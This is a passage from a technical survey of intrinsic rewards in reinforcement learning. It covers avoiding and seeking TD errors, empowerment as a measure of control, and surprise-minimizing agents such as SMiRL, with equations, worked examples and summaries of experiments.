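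It is less obvious how $C$ keeps the agent off the patches, because it covers only the next step, and the noise comes when the agent leaves a slippery cell. The step into one gives the usual −1, so with accurate values its TD error would be close to zero and $C$ would not discourage it. Inside a patch, all four directions are equally noisy. The agent must therefore avoid the patches mainly because the learned values never quite settle. At a fixed learning rate of 0.1, the random rewards alone would keep the value of a slippery cell fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 1.5, which causes TD errors on the step into the cell. This effect would fade if the learning rate shrank to zero.

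For the second experiment, Gehring and Precup introduced a version that does look ahead:

$$C(s,a) \leftarrow C(s,a) - \alpha'\big(|\delta| + C(s,a) - \gamma_2\, C(s',a')\big).$$

This makes $C$ a discounted sum of future errors. At $\gamma_2 = 0.9$, a step into a slippery cell would have a $C$ of about −5 or lower.

In that experiment the agent could take either of two equally long paths to a goal. Several states looked the same to the agent, but one path contained a state that looked different from all the others. The environment was deterministic. The TD errors arose because the agent used one estimate for several states with different values. With $C$, the agent settled on the more recognizable path sooner. A moderate weight of $\omega = 0.5$ helped, while a very large one slowed learning because the agent explored too little. The two paths gave the same return, so preferring one did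 not reduce the agent's return. The experiment did not test a case where the path that is harder to recognize is also the better one.

The third task was to keep a simulated helicopter hovering over a point in random winds. The agent encoded the 12-dimensional state in 4,608 features and chose among 256 actions, from four settings for each of four controls. A method that scales quadratically with the number of features would need a matrix of about 21 million entries. Gehring and Precup tuned the learning rate for plain Sarsa and used the same rate for the other agents, which favours the baseline. Over 50 runs, both agents that used $C$ stayed in the air significantly longer than plain Sarsa. With $\omega = 50$, the agent improved drastically early on but remained too cautious and ended with a suboptimal policy.

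Gehring and Precup attribute the gain to the nature of the task, in which a single bad action can crash the helicopter but staying up takes many good ones. A cautious agent therefore survives longer and has more flight time to learn from. It can also put off a doubtful action, because many sequences of actions lead back to the same situation. Gehring and Precup recommend lowering $\omega$ over time where safety is not critical.

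The update rules suggest why $\omega = 50$ was too much. Take an action whose $C$ is still near zero. In a table, a step with error $\delta$ changes its score by

$$\alpha\delta - \omega\alpha'|\delta| = \alpha\big(\delta - \omega\beta|\delta|\big).$$

If $\omega\beta$ is greater than 1, the score falls even when an outcome is better than expected. In the helicopter runs, $\alpha$ was 0.02, $\beta$ was 0.1 and $\omega\beta$ was 5. An outcome 10 points better than expected would raise $Q$ by 0.2 and lower $\omega C$ by 1. The score would recover if the agent kept repeating the action until the outcome was no longer a surprise, but the lower score makes the agent less likely to repeat it.

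### Where the measure misleads

Gehring and Precup acknowledge that $C$ reflects both randomness in the environment and errors in values the agent has not yet learned. They treat this as useful, since the agent first explores what is stable or already learned. But more practice would remove the learning errors, though not the randomness, and an agent that avoids situations with large errors does not get that practice.

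The measure also doesn't reliably track control. Ratitch had noticed that, under Sarsa, a highly controllable next state can make the value estimate for the step before it noisier, because different next actions lead to different values. As an extreme example, suppose that in the rooms from the first section, one of the four pictures gives a reward of 1 and the agent has learned the correct values for its current policy.

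| Room | Ratitch's $\kappa$ | $C$, random actions | $C$, best action every time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: nothing changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: random pictures | 0 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| C: four levers | 1 | −0.375$\gamma$ | 0 |

While the agent in room C pulls levers at random, its next reward is as uncertain as in room B, and $C$ is almost as low for $\gamma$ near 1. This uncertainty comes entirely from the agent's own choices. Once the agent always pulls the best lever, $C$ rises to the top score, the same as in room A, where the agent can do nothing. By Ratitch's measure, only room C offers any control, whatever the agent does there.

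The starting value of $C$ matters too, and Gehring and Precup do not give it. Zero is the obvious choice for a table, but it is also the best score possible, so an action the agent has never tried looks perfectly safe. With $\alpha' = 0.002$, as in the helicopter task, $C$ needs about 350 tries of an action to move halfway to its true value. An agent that starts this way is drawn to the unknown, much like the optimistic explorers that Gehring and Precup wanted to avoid, and some of its early progress might come from that. A designer who wants the agent to treat the unknown as dangerous has to start $C$ well below zero, and the agent will then rarely try anything new. (Ratitch started her estimates high on purpose, to make the agent try every action at first.)

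Using absolute errors also has the drawback of understating the risk of rare disasters. Absolute errors are robust to outliers, which helps when the outliers are estimation errors, but a rare disaster is also an outlier and so gets little weight. Suppose an action is harmless 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise loses 1,000 points. Its mean absolute deviation is about 2, less than half that of a slippery cell, while its standard deviation is about 32.

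### Seeking large errors instead

Gehring and Precup remark that one could also reward uncertain TD errors instead of penalizing them. Simmons-Edler, Eisner and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Prediction Error as an Exploration Objective in Deep RL*, did so with a method called QXplore. It trains two value functions, each with its own policy. One learns the task as usual. The other receives $|\delta|$, the absolute TD error of the first, as its reward:

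$$r_x = \big|\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big|.$$

Because the second value function adds up future errors, it can lead the agent through well-known states to distant states where $Q$ is wrong. Both value functions learn from the same recorded experience, so the first also learns from what the agent experiences while following the second. As in Gehring and Precup's method, the task values never include the bonus.

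Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared QXplore with random network distillation, a method that rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network and so favours unfamiliar states. The two did about equally well on a running task that gave no reward until the simulated animal had moved five units forward. QXplore did much better on three robot-arm tasks whose goal changed between episodes, and random network distillation beat random behaviour only on the easiest of them. The contrast was clearest on a version of the running task with a trap, in which the agent received 0 per step near the start, −1 further out, and 100 once it had moved five units forward. The penalties produced TD errors, which led QXplore outwards to the large reward. An agent that minimized TD errors would have had a reason to stay at the start beyond avoiding the penalties.

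If all rewards are zero, a perfect value function has no TD errors for QXplore to seek. In practice QXplore still explored, because a neural network that has learned to output a constant does so accurately only near its training data. Its outputs drift on inputs far from that data, and the drift acts as a novelty bonus. The same drift would keep an agent that avoids TD errors close to what it has already seen.

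Late in training, when the task policy reached the reward reliably, the error-seeking policy would run up to the reward threshold and stop short, or cross it and run back. The states there were no longer new, but the value estimate changed so sharply at the threshold that TD errors persisted. Replacing the TD error with the error in predicting only the next reward made the method fail, so the method needed a signal with information about later rewards.

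QXplore was hard to combine with a common type of learned policy for continuous actions. In *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization*, Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025) traced the instability of methods like QXplore to three causes and addressed each in a method called Stable Error-seeking Exploration.

One cause is that the error-seeking policy can collect experience too different from what the task policy would encounter. Their agent therefore samples between actions proposed by the two policies, with a higher probability for the one with the larger advantage.

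A second cause is that errors are never negative, so an agent that adds them up gains by prolonging the episode. Suppose that reaching the goal would end the episode with an error of 1, while wandering about gives errors of 0.05 indefinitely. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the wandering is worth 0.05/0.01 = 5, and the agent avoids the goal. Griesbach and D'Eramo instead have it seek the single largest discounted error on its path:

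$$Q_x(s,a) \leftarrow \max\big(r_x,\; \gamma \max_{a'} Q_x(s',a')\big).$$

Now the goal is worth 1 and the wandering 0.05.

The remaining cause is that the errors change whenever the task values change. The error-seeking value function accounts for this by taking the current task values at 16 probe points as an extra input.

They added the method to two standard algorithms and tested it without retuning on eight simulated control tasks, each with three kinds of reward. The method made little difference when rewards guided the agent at every step. It helped somewhat when rewards were sparse, and a great deal when every action was also penalized. With these penalties, Soft Actor-Critic, the stronger of the two algorithms, never learned to swing up a pendulum without the method. There were exceptions, including a hopping robot that did not improve even with difficult rewards. In the other algorithm,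 seeking the single largest error hurt performance when rewards were sparse. Random actions could occasionally reach the goal in every task, so the results do not extend to problems where random actions never find a reward.

Griesbach and D'Eramo acknowledge that random rewards could trap their agent. Gehring and Precup's slippery cells are such a trap, because each step from one produces an average error of 5.5 however well the agent knows the cell. The cells act like a noisy television, with random rewards in place of random pictures. Random pictures would not trap the agent once it had learned that they do not affect its return.

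### When to seek errors and when to avoid them

Seeking TD errors makes sense when most of them come from ignorance, as in a nearly deterministic simulator, where a failed attempt wastes only time and the errors shrink as the agent learns. Avoiding them makes sense when they come from noise that practice can't remove, or when one mistake ends the attempt, provided that a cautious agent can still reach a good policy. The helicopter could improve in small steps from a stable hover, whereas the trap in the running task meant that the agent had to incur penalties before it could improve. Simmons-Edler and colleagues make the same distinction when they call their own exploration "risky" and Gehring and Precup's "safe". They advise against using their own method without further constraints where failures have real consequences.

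The two studies also measured success differently. Ratitch judged her agents by separate test runs of the policy they had learned, so penalties for slipping during training did not count and noisy actions were worth sampling. Gehring and Precup measured how long the helicopter flew while the agent was still learning, so every crash counted. This difference explains much of why Precup worked on seeking randomness in 2003 and on avoiding it in 2013.

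None of these studies tried both signs on the same task. An agent cannot tell from the size of an error which sign it needs, because a slippery cell and an unlearned value can produce the same $|\delta|$. A better clue is whether the average error falls as the agent repeats the action, which learning progress measures. $C$ keeps only a running average and does not record the trend.

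## From 2005: empowerment as a measure of control

Ratitch's controllability is a share, so it does not count how many options an agent has. A measure that does came from biology. In two 2005 papers, *Empowerment* and *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire asked how animals cope when a single wrong action can kill them. Evolution gives too little feedback to prepare an animal for every situation, so they looked for a general guide to which situations are good. Sugar helps a bacterium, rank helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person because each lets its owner do more. Othello players use a similar rule of thumb and prefer positions that leave them more moves.

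### Actions as messages

Counting the available actions is not enough, because a hundred actions may all have the same result. Klyubin and his colleagues therefore borrowed a quantity from the theory of communication. A channel turns a sent signal into a received one, possibly with errors. Its capacity is the largest mutual information between the two that any way of choosing the signals can achieve. In their proposal, the agent sends a sequence of $n$ actions, $A = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, and receives its own sensor reading $S_n$ after the last of them. The $n$-step empowerment of a state $s$ is the capacity of that channel:

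$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(A)} I(A; S_n \mid s) = \max_{p(A)} \big[\, H(S_n \mid s) - H(S_n \mid A, s) \,\big].$$

The first entropy measures how varied the outcomes are, and the second measures how unpredictable the outcome remains once the actions are known. A state has high empowerment only if the first is large and the second is small. The room whose screen steps through its pictures by itself had the same predictive power, by Still and Precup's measure, as the room with four levers. Its empowerment is zero, however, because only one picture can follow each picture.

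The formula gives the potential empowerment described in the first section. Viteri and colleagues describe the calculation as a hypothetical probe, which the agent never has to carry out. Maximizing over action distributions matters when many actions have the same effect. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, give the example of 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last to another. An agent choosing uniformly would have only 0.08 bits of influence, but its empowerment is 1 bit, since it could use the last action half the time. The difference matters more over longer horizons. In another of their examples, a wrong action leads to a state with no exit. Over five steps, choosing uniformly among the 32 action sequences gives about 0.19 bits, because most end in the trap, while the best distribution still gives 1 bit.

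The original definition is open-loop, so the probe fixes all $n$ actions in advance. This can understate an agent's control. Suppose two levers produce different pictures, and a light that comes on at random as red or green swaps their effects when it is green. If the final reading shows only the picture, an agent that chooses a lever beforehand has 0 bits of influence over it, while one that looks at the light first has 1 bit. Closed-loop versions, such as the one in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), let each action depend on what the agent has observed so far. Most early work used the open-loop form because it is much easier to compute.

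### Cells and levers

In a deterministic world, each action sequence has one outcome, so the second entropy is zero. The first entropy is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, and empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of those outcomes. An agent on an open grid that can move in four directions or stay put can reach $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells in $n$ steps. In two steps it can reach 13 cells, so its empowerment is $\log_2 13 \approx 3.70$ bits. From a corner, it can reach only 6 cells in two steps, so its empowerment is 2.58 bits.

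Counting outcomes no longer measures empowerment when there is noise. Suppose each of two levers brings up its own picture 90% of the time and the other lever's picture otherwise. There are still two outcomes, but the empowerment is only 0.53 bits, the same as for a coin that a person accidentally turns over one time in ten.

Empowerment also depends on how a lever fails. If a failed pull leaves the screen blank, the outcome is as unpredictable as before, at 0.47 bits, but there are now three possible outcomes, with an entropy of 1.37 bits. Empowerment is then 0.90 bits, because the agent never mistakes one lever's effect for the other's.

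An agent that maximizes empowerment may therefore choose less predictable actions. Four levers that work 90% of the time, and otherwise show one of the other three pictures at random, give 1.37 bits, while two perfectly reliable levers give 1 bit, so the agent would choose the four unreliable levers. As *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* notes, capacity describes how much a channel can carry over many uses. It does not guarantee the result of any single pull.

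### Computing the capacity

For noisy channels, Klyubin and his colleagues used a standard method now known as the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It requires the probability $p(s' \mid A)$ of every outcome $s'$ after every sequence $A$, and it proceeds as follows.

1. Give every sequence the same probability $p(A)$.
2. Compute how often each outcome would then occur: $q(s') = \sum_A p(A)\, p(s' \mid A)$.
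3. For each sequence, compute how far its outcomes differ from that average: $d(A) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid A) \log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid A)}{q(s')}$.
4. Multiply each $p(A)$ by $2^{d(A)}$ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the average of $d(A)$, which is the current estimate of empowerment, stops changing.

In an example with three buttons, two bring up the same picture and the third brings up a different one. At first each button has probability 1/3, so the pictures occur with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and the estimate is 0.92 bits. Step 4 multiplies the probability of each duplicate button by 1.5 and that of the third by 3. After rescaling, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the estimate is the correct value of 1 bit. One round is always enough in a deterministic world, but a noisy one usually takes more. $d(A)$ is the same divergence that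 Still and Precup used as an exploration bonus, applied here to whole sequences.

Empowerment is hard to compute over long horizons because there are so many action sequences. With five actions, there are $5^n$ sequences of $n$ steps, which is 3,125 for five steps and about 9.8 million for ten. Continuous states add to the difficulty because the sum over outcomes becomes an integral. Jung and his colleagues estimate this integral by drawing sample outcomes for each sequence and checking how likely every other sequence was to produce them. The number of checks per round therefore grows with the square of the number of sequences. With 200 samples per sequence, each round takes about 3 million checks for a three-step horizon and about $2 \times 10^{16}$ for a ten-step horizon. Each further step multiplies the number of checks by 25.

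Researchers soon looked for shortcuts for computing empowerment. A review also titled *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes one by Anthony and colleagues, which keeps only the few action sequences that contribute most and builds longer ones from their endpoints. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) samples random sequences in a deterministic world and counts the distinct outcomes. This works well if random sequences reach all outcomes about equally often, but it misses rare ones. If one outcome follows from 91% of sequences and nine others from 1% each, 100 samples find fewer than seven of the ten on average. Neither method made exact computation possible in large environments. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still gives that as the reason for estimating empowerment with neural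 networks, which a later section covers.

### The link with control theory

Engineers had studied control long before 2005. In control theory, a system is controllable if its inputs can steer it to any state, and observable if its outputs reveal which state it is in. Empowerment combines elements of both, because an effect counts only if the agent can cause it and later sense it. The connection is clearest for a linear system with Gaussian noise, where

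$$S_n = T A + Z.$$

The matrix $T$ describes how the actions affect the final reading, and $Z$ is the noise. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) writes $T$ as a product of two matrices, one that maps the actions to the state and one that selects the parts of the state the agent senses.

A standard decomposition splits $T$ into independent channels, each of which multiplies its input by a gain $\sigma_i$. If the noise in each channel has variance 1 and the actions have a total power of at most $P$, then

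$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{\sum_i P_i \le P} \; \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2\!\big(1 + \sigma_i^2 P_i\big).$$

(The 2013 review omits the square on $\sigma_i$.) Power here is the average squared size of the actions. The best allocation, called water-filling, gives power to the strongest channel first and includes the next once extra power would add as much there as in the first. A direction that the actions cannot affect or the sensors cannot register has a gain of zero and adds nothing to the capacity. The classical theory counts the directions with a gain above zero, whereas empowerment also depends on how large each gain is relative to the noise. With no noise, the capacity would be infinite.

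The power limit can change which state has higher empowerment. Suppose one state has a single channel with a squared gain of 9 and another has two channels with squared gains of 4. At $P = 0.1$ the first state has 0.46 bits and the second 0.26, but at $P = 10$ the first has 3.25 and the second 4.39. The 2013 review reports the same effect in a simulated pendulum. With a weak motor, maximizing empowerment swings the pendulum up, but with a strong one it can leave the pendulum hanging, because the motor can move it anywhere from there.

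### What agents did without a task reward

The first demonstrations only mapped empowerment and did not have an agent use it to choose actions. In a maze of 10 by 10 cells, Klyubin and his colleagues found that two-step empowerment ranged from 1.58 bits, for 3 reachable cells, to 3.70 bits. Ten-step empowerment was generally higher in cells that were closer on average to the rest of the maze, even though the calculation covered only ten steps.

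They also placed a box on an open grid. Far from the box, five-step empowerment was 5.93 bits. If the box was fixed, empowerment was slightly lower near it, because the box blocked some paths. If the agent could push the box and sense its position, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent could now end in the same cell with the box in different positions. If the agent could push the box but not sense it, empowerment was the same everywhere.

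The next step was to let the agent use such a map to choose its actions. At every step, it computes the empowerment of each state it could move to next and takes the action that leads to the highest empowerment. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) applied this to a pole hinged to a cart, with two possible pushes. The agent balanced the pole without being rewarded for it. Near the upright position it can still send the pole either way, but past a critical angle the pole falls whatever the agent does, and empowerment is zero. States in which the pole leaned to one side while swinging back had up to 0.07 bits more empowerment than the upright state, but the agent could not reach them by its own actions.

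Jung and his colleagues extended the method to continuous states and harder tasks. The table includes the cart for comparison.

| Task | Steps ahead and sequences | Knowledge given to the agent | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pole on a cart | 10 steps, 1,024 | Dynamics | Balanced the pole |
| Pendulum with a weak motor | 3 steps, 125 | Dynamics | Swung up and balanced |
| Bicycle | 3 steps, 125 | Dynamics | Stayed up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starts |
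| Acrobot, a two-link gymnast | 5 steps, 243 | Dynamics and a ready-made balancing action | Swung up into a handstand and held it |
| Pendulum, unknown dynamics | 3 steps, 125 | Own experience only | Settled into balancing after 3 episodes |

For the two pendulum tasks and the bicycle, each step in the table lasted for one or more steps of the simulation. The pendulum's motor was too weak to lift it directly, so the agent had to swing it back and forth first. With known dynamics, the agent's behaviour was close to that of a controller optimized for the task, even though the agent looked only three steps ahead. The acrobot is weaker evidence because its two basic actions, full force one way or the other, could not hold a handstand, so Jung and his colleagues added a third action taken from a controller they had designed for that position. By maximizing empowerment, the agent reached the handstand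 and selected the controller, but the controller alone could then have kept the acrobot there.

In the last experiment the agent had to learn the dynamics. It fitted a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical model, to the transitions it had seen and computed empowerment from the model's predictions. To make it explore, Jung and his colleagues raised the scores of actions with uncertain predicted outcomes, up to the highest possible empowerment. They compared the agent with R-MAX, an algorithm that treats unvisited states as highly rewarding and therefore visits nearly all of them. R-MAX needed between 23 and 165 episodes to reach its best performance, depending on how finely it divided the states, although it then did somewhat better at the task than the empowerment agent.

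This comparison does not show that empowerment makes an agent explore efficiently. The incentive to try unknown actions came from the added uncertainty bonus. The empowerment agent's smooth model could also generalize from a few transitions, while R-MAX had to learn each cell of its grid separately. R-MAX also had to discover where the task reward was, which the empowerment agent did not need to do because the position it preferred happened to be the goal.

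Jung and his colleagues acknowledge the last point. Their tasks all consist of staying "alive", and a fallen bicycle has zero empowerment because no action affects it. If the task were to hold the pendulum at an oblique angle, maximizing empowerment would not solve it. In a maze with an arbitrary goal, an agent that maximizes empowerment can at best wait somewhere central.

In a 2014 study, Salge and his colleagues let an agent change its surroundings in a three-dimensional block world inspired by Minecraft. They gave the agent an exact model of the world and measured its empowerment by counting only the locations it could reach. Agents with different bodies built recognizably different structures. An agent facing a hazard first secured its survival and then made more of the world accessible.

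### What the designer still has to choose

These agents had no task reward, but their designers made other choices that affected the result. They chose which sensor readings to count, which mattered in the example of the box that the agent could not sense. The cart experiment counted only the angle of the pole. They also chose the horizon. If it is too short, a box just out of reach has no effect on empowerment. If it is so long that the agent can reach everything from everywhere, all states have the same empowerment, so it cannot guide the agent. The 2013 review calls this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because the gods were too powerful to find one place better than another. A sensor that records every past action causes the same problem, since every action sequence then produces a different reading.

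In continuous systems the designer also has to choose how much noise to assume. Too little noise gives every action sequence a distinct outcome, so all states score the maximum, while too much makes the effects of different actions indistinguishable. Jung and his colleagues set the noise, horizon and step size for each task by trial and error.

An agent's estimate of empowerment also depends on the quality of its model. The agent may predict outcomes poorly in a place it has rarely visited, so that place looks as noisy as one that really is random. Salge and his colleagues point out that an agent maximizing empowerment would avoid both, although exploring the unfamiliar place might show that it offers more control than anywhere the agent already knows.

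## From 2009: rewarding familiar states

Empowerment favours states from which an agent could reach many others. The neuroscientist Karl Friston, by contrast, started from the observation that living things keep to a tiny fraction of the states they could be in. A fish stays in water, and a human body stays close to 37 °C. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) presents a theory of behaviour based on this observation, without using reward. Ten years later, a group based mainly at Berkeley turned part of the theory into an intrinsic reward, but left out the built-in expectations that Friston's theory relies on.

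### Living things and surprise

An organism that keeps to a few states has low state entropy. Over a long life, state entropy equals the average surprisal of the states the organism passes through, so to stay alive it has to avoid states that are improbable for its kind. According to the free-energy principle, the purpose of all adaptive behaviour is to avoid such states.

The organism cannot compute surprisal directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. From its own model of the world it can compute a substitute called free energy, which is never smaller than the surprisal:

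$$F = -\log p(o) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p(\text{causes} \mid o)\big).$$

Here $o$ is what the organism senses and $q$ is its guess about what caused $o$. The second term measures how far that guess is from the answer Bayes' rule would give. The organism can reduce the second term by perceiving better and the first by acting to change $o$.

Friston and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated agent whose model predicted that it would move along a Lorenz attractor, a looping, chaotic path. Nothing in its environment moved that way, and without action the agent would have come to rest. But it acted to make its sensations match its predictions, and so followed the path even when an outside force pushed it. They used the same approach on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. In both cases, the designers gave the agent a built-in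 expectation instead of a reward.

### The dark room

Friston and colleagues report that when friends hear their theory that organisms minimize surprise, they usually ask right away why organisms don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The researchers reply that the theory fits going to bed rather well, but that nobody can stay there because hunger and thirst soon lead to surprising states.

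Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) gave a fuller answer in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston argues that surprise depends on the agent's model. A dark room has low sensory entropy, $H(s)$, but the agent minimizes average surprise under its model $m$, which he writes as $H(s \mid m)$. Someone who arrives for a football match to find the stadium empty is surprised, although an empty stadium offers very little variety. Animals that evolved to live in caves expect darkness and stay there.

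Suppose an agent has a built-in model that gives a 0.9 probability of light at every moment. The table compares three places, in bits per moment.

| Place | Entropy of the light | Average surprisal under the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always dark | 0 | 3.32 |
| Light nine moments in ten | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Always light | 0 | 0.15 |

The dark room is now the worst of the three, as Friston argues, but the best is a room where the light never goes out, which is just as monotonous. An expectation about single moments only replaces one unchanging room with another. For an agent to move about, its model must expect change over time. Friston says that organisms' models must include wandering because they evolved in a changing world.

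Thornton objects that the reply makes the theory compatible with almost any behaviour. He imagines four robots filming a football match, all of which minimize surprise but assign probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view, and another does nothing. A third wanders off and stares at a tartan flag. The last recognizes an elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot whose model suits its surroundings. Clark accepts much of this but doubts that minimizing surprise can explain every important feature of the resulting model. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has restated the objection in a recent book, and *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* defends the principle by pointing again to the agent's model.

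Under this reply, someone building an agent has to design the model's beliefs instead of a reward. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* allows the necessary beliefs to be innate or learned, but an artificial agent has no evolutionary history, so its designer has to supply any innate ones. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, observes that the built-in preferences in active inference, the method of choosing actions that grew out of Friston's theory, work in practice much like an ad hoc reward function. Active inference also gives agents a separate reason to explore, because the quantity they minimize when choosing a plan includes a term for the information they expect to gain.

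Friston's reply does not apply to an agent that starts with no expectations. Thornton argues in the conversation that if an agent's probabilities are the frequencies of what it has sensed, it does best to block out its senses or go to the least stimulating place and stay there. The first moments in the dark may surprise it, but each moment makes darkness more frequent in its record and therefore less surprising. Furutanpey and Dustdar say the same about intrinsic rewards that encode no preferences, and add that SMiRL avoids this outcome only because its designers restrict it to environments that change on their own.

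### A reward for what has happened before

Glen Berseth and colleagues posted *SMiRL* in 2019, and the machine-learning conference ICLR selected it for an oral presentation in 2021. The agent keeps a record of the states it has visited in the current episode and fits a probability model $p_\theta$ to them, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The reward for the next state is its log probability under that model:

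$$r_t = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t).$$

This reward is surprisal with the sign reversed. Unlike the surprisal bonus of Achiam and Sastry, it uses a model $p_\theta$ that does not depend on the previous state or the action. A transition the agent could predict perfectly therefore still earns a low reward if it leads to an unfamiliar state.

Take a state with one binary feature, such as whether a certain square on a game board is filled, and suppose it was filled in 9 of the 10 states so far. The model gives "filled" a probability of 0.9. With natural logarithms, which the rest of this example uses, a filled square earns $\ln 0.9 = -0.11$ and an empty one earns $\ln 0.1 = -2.30$. For a board with many squares, the model treats each square as independent and the rewards add up:

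$$r(s) = \sum_i \big[ s_i \ln \theta_i + (1-s_i) \ln(1-\theta_i) \big],$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if square $i$ is filled and $\theta_i$ is the share of earlier states in which it was filled. An estimate of exactly 0 would make the first filling of that square infinitely bad, so an implementation has to keep the estimates slightly away from 0 and 1.

The agent's choices also change the model. Suppose 490 steps of the episode remain and the agent can control the square. The table gives the total reward it would collect.

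| What happens to the square | Total reward |
| --- | --- |
| It stays filled | −4 |
| It stays empty | −43 |
| It is filled nine times in ten, at random | about −160 |

Keeping the square empty earns little reward at first, but after eight more empty observations the model considers the two values equally likely, and from then on "empty" is the more likely one. If the agent had no way to keep the square filled, it would do much better to keep it empty than to let it vary. An agent that maximizes this reward over a whole episode may therefore accept surprise now to reach a place with less surprise later. The same reward also favors staying in the dark room, since any state becomes familiar to an agent that stays in it.

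### The entropy bound

Berseth and colleagues derive the reward from state entropy. If the agent's states at time $t$ follow the distribution $d$, then

$$H(s_t) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log d(s_t)\big] \le -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the negative of the expected reward, so raising the reward lowers an upper bound on the entropy. The two sides are equal when the model is accurate. If the square in the example were filled only half the time but the model still assigned that a probability of 0.9, the entropy would be 0.69 and the right-hand side 1.20.

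In this bound, $d$ should be the distribution of the next state given the episode so far, because the model also conditions on it. Suppose each episode puts the agent in one of four different rooms at random, and nothing in the rooms ever changes. The rewards soon approach zero, even though the agent's states have 2 bits of entropy across episodes. So the reward favours an agent whose states are predictable within each episode, whether or not the episodes resemble each other.

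### Making the reward learnable

Because the reward depends on past observations, the same screen can earn −0.11 in one episode and −2.30 in another, and a policy given only the screen cannot predict which. SMiRL therefore adds the model's parameters $\theta$ and the number of steps $t$ to the state. The step count is needed because each new observation changes the model less as $t$ grows. After 9 filled squares in 10 observations, one empty square lowers the estimate from 0.90 to 0.82, but after 900 in 1,000 it barely changes the estimate. With these additions, the reward and the next model depend only on the current extended state and the next observation, so standard reinforcement-learning algorithms apply.

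One round of training goes as follows.

1. Start an episode with a new record that contains only the first state.
2. Choose an action from the current state, $\theta$ and $t$.
3. Observe the next state and compute its log probability under the model as it stood before this observation.
4. Add the state to the record and refit the model.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the episode ends.
6. After several episodes, update the policy with a standard algorithm, using the stored rewards.

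In each episode, the agent rebuilds its model of what is familiar, but it trains its policy across all episodes.

For continuous states, such as the joint angles of a robot, Berseth and colleagues fit a separate bell curve to each reading, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$r(s) = -\sum_i \left( \ln \sigma_i + \frac{(s_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} \right).$$

A reading that never changes makes $\sigma_i$ shrink towards zero and the reward grow without limit. A reading at its mean gives a reward of 2.3 when $\sigma_i = 0.1$ and 4.6 when $\sigma_i = 0.01$. Some experiments used a neural network called a variational autoencoder to compress each observation into a few numbers, and measured familiarity on those. The network kept learning from one episode to the next, so the reward for the same history could change during training. In theory this could stop the policy from converging,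 but the agents learned faster with the autoencoder on three of the tasks.

### Environments that do not stay still

SMiRL relies on what Berseth and colleagues call unstable environments, where disruptive events keep occurring unless the agent acts. They give the example of a robot outdoors in changing weather. Building a shelter brings unfamiliar sights at first, but inside it the robot's observations change little. In a stable environment, an agent can usually keep its state entropy low by doing nothing.

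They chose unstable test environments. Their version of Tetris has a board 4 squares wide and 10 high, and pieces of three squares each. Pieces keep arriving, and the board soon fills unless the player completes rows. In two scenarios based on the shooting game Doom, enemies throw fireballs at the agent. The remaining tests used a simulated two-legged robot that can move only in a vertical plane, and a maze called HauntedHouse.

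They compared SMiRL with two curious agents, one using the prediction-error bonus of Pathak and colleagues and one using random network distillation. An "oracle" trained on the task reward served as a reference. They averaged 6 training runs with different random seeds for Tetris and Doom, and 12 for the robot.

SMiRL learned to play Tetris almost perfectly. After 3,000 rounds of training it no longer lost, matching an oracle that received a reward of −1 for every loss. Completing rows clears them, which keeps the board low and similar to what the agent has seen before. The curious agents built increasingly varied piles, and their play got worse as they trained. Similarly, in Doom, SMiRL learned to dodge fireballs, while the curious agents took more and more damage.

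In three separate tasks, the robot slid towards a cliff at 1 metre per second, stood on a small platform moving backwards at the same speed, and balanced on a pedestal while random forces pushed it and boxes flew at it. In all three, SMiRL reduced the number of episodes in which the robot fell. The robot learned to brace itself at the edge of the cliff and to jump forward on the moving platform. Curious agents jumped off the cliff and the pedestal, because falling produces many different states.

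All of these tasks penalize the player for losing control of an orderly situation, so the reward and the task largely favor the same behavior. The results show that rewarding familiarity can teach an agent complicated skills when maintaining order requires them. They provide little evidence about tasks that require creating disorder or reaching new states. Berseth and colleagues also note that including or omitting a type of observation can change what the agent does. The choice of observations mattered for Kaplan and Oudeyer's robot head too.

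### What happens after a death

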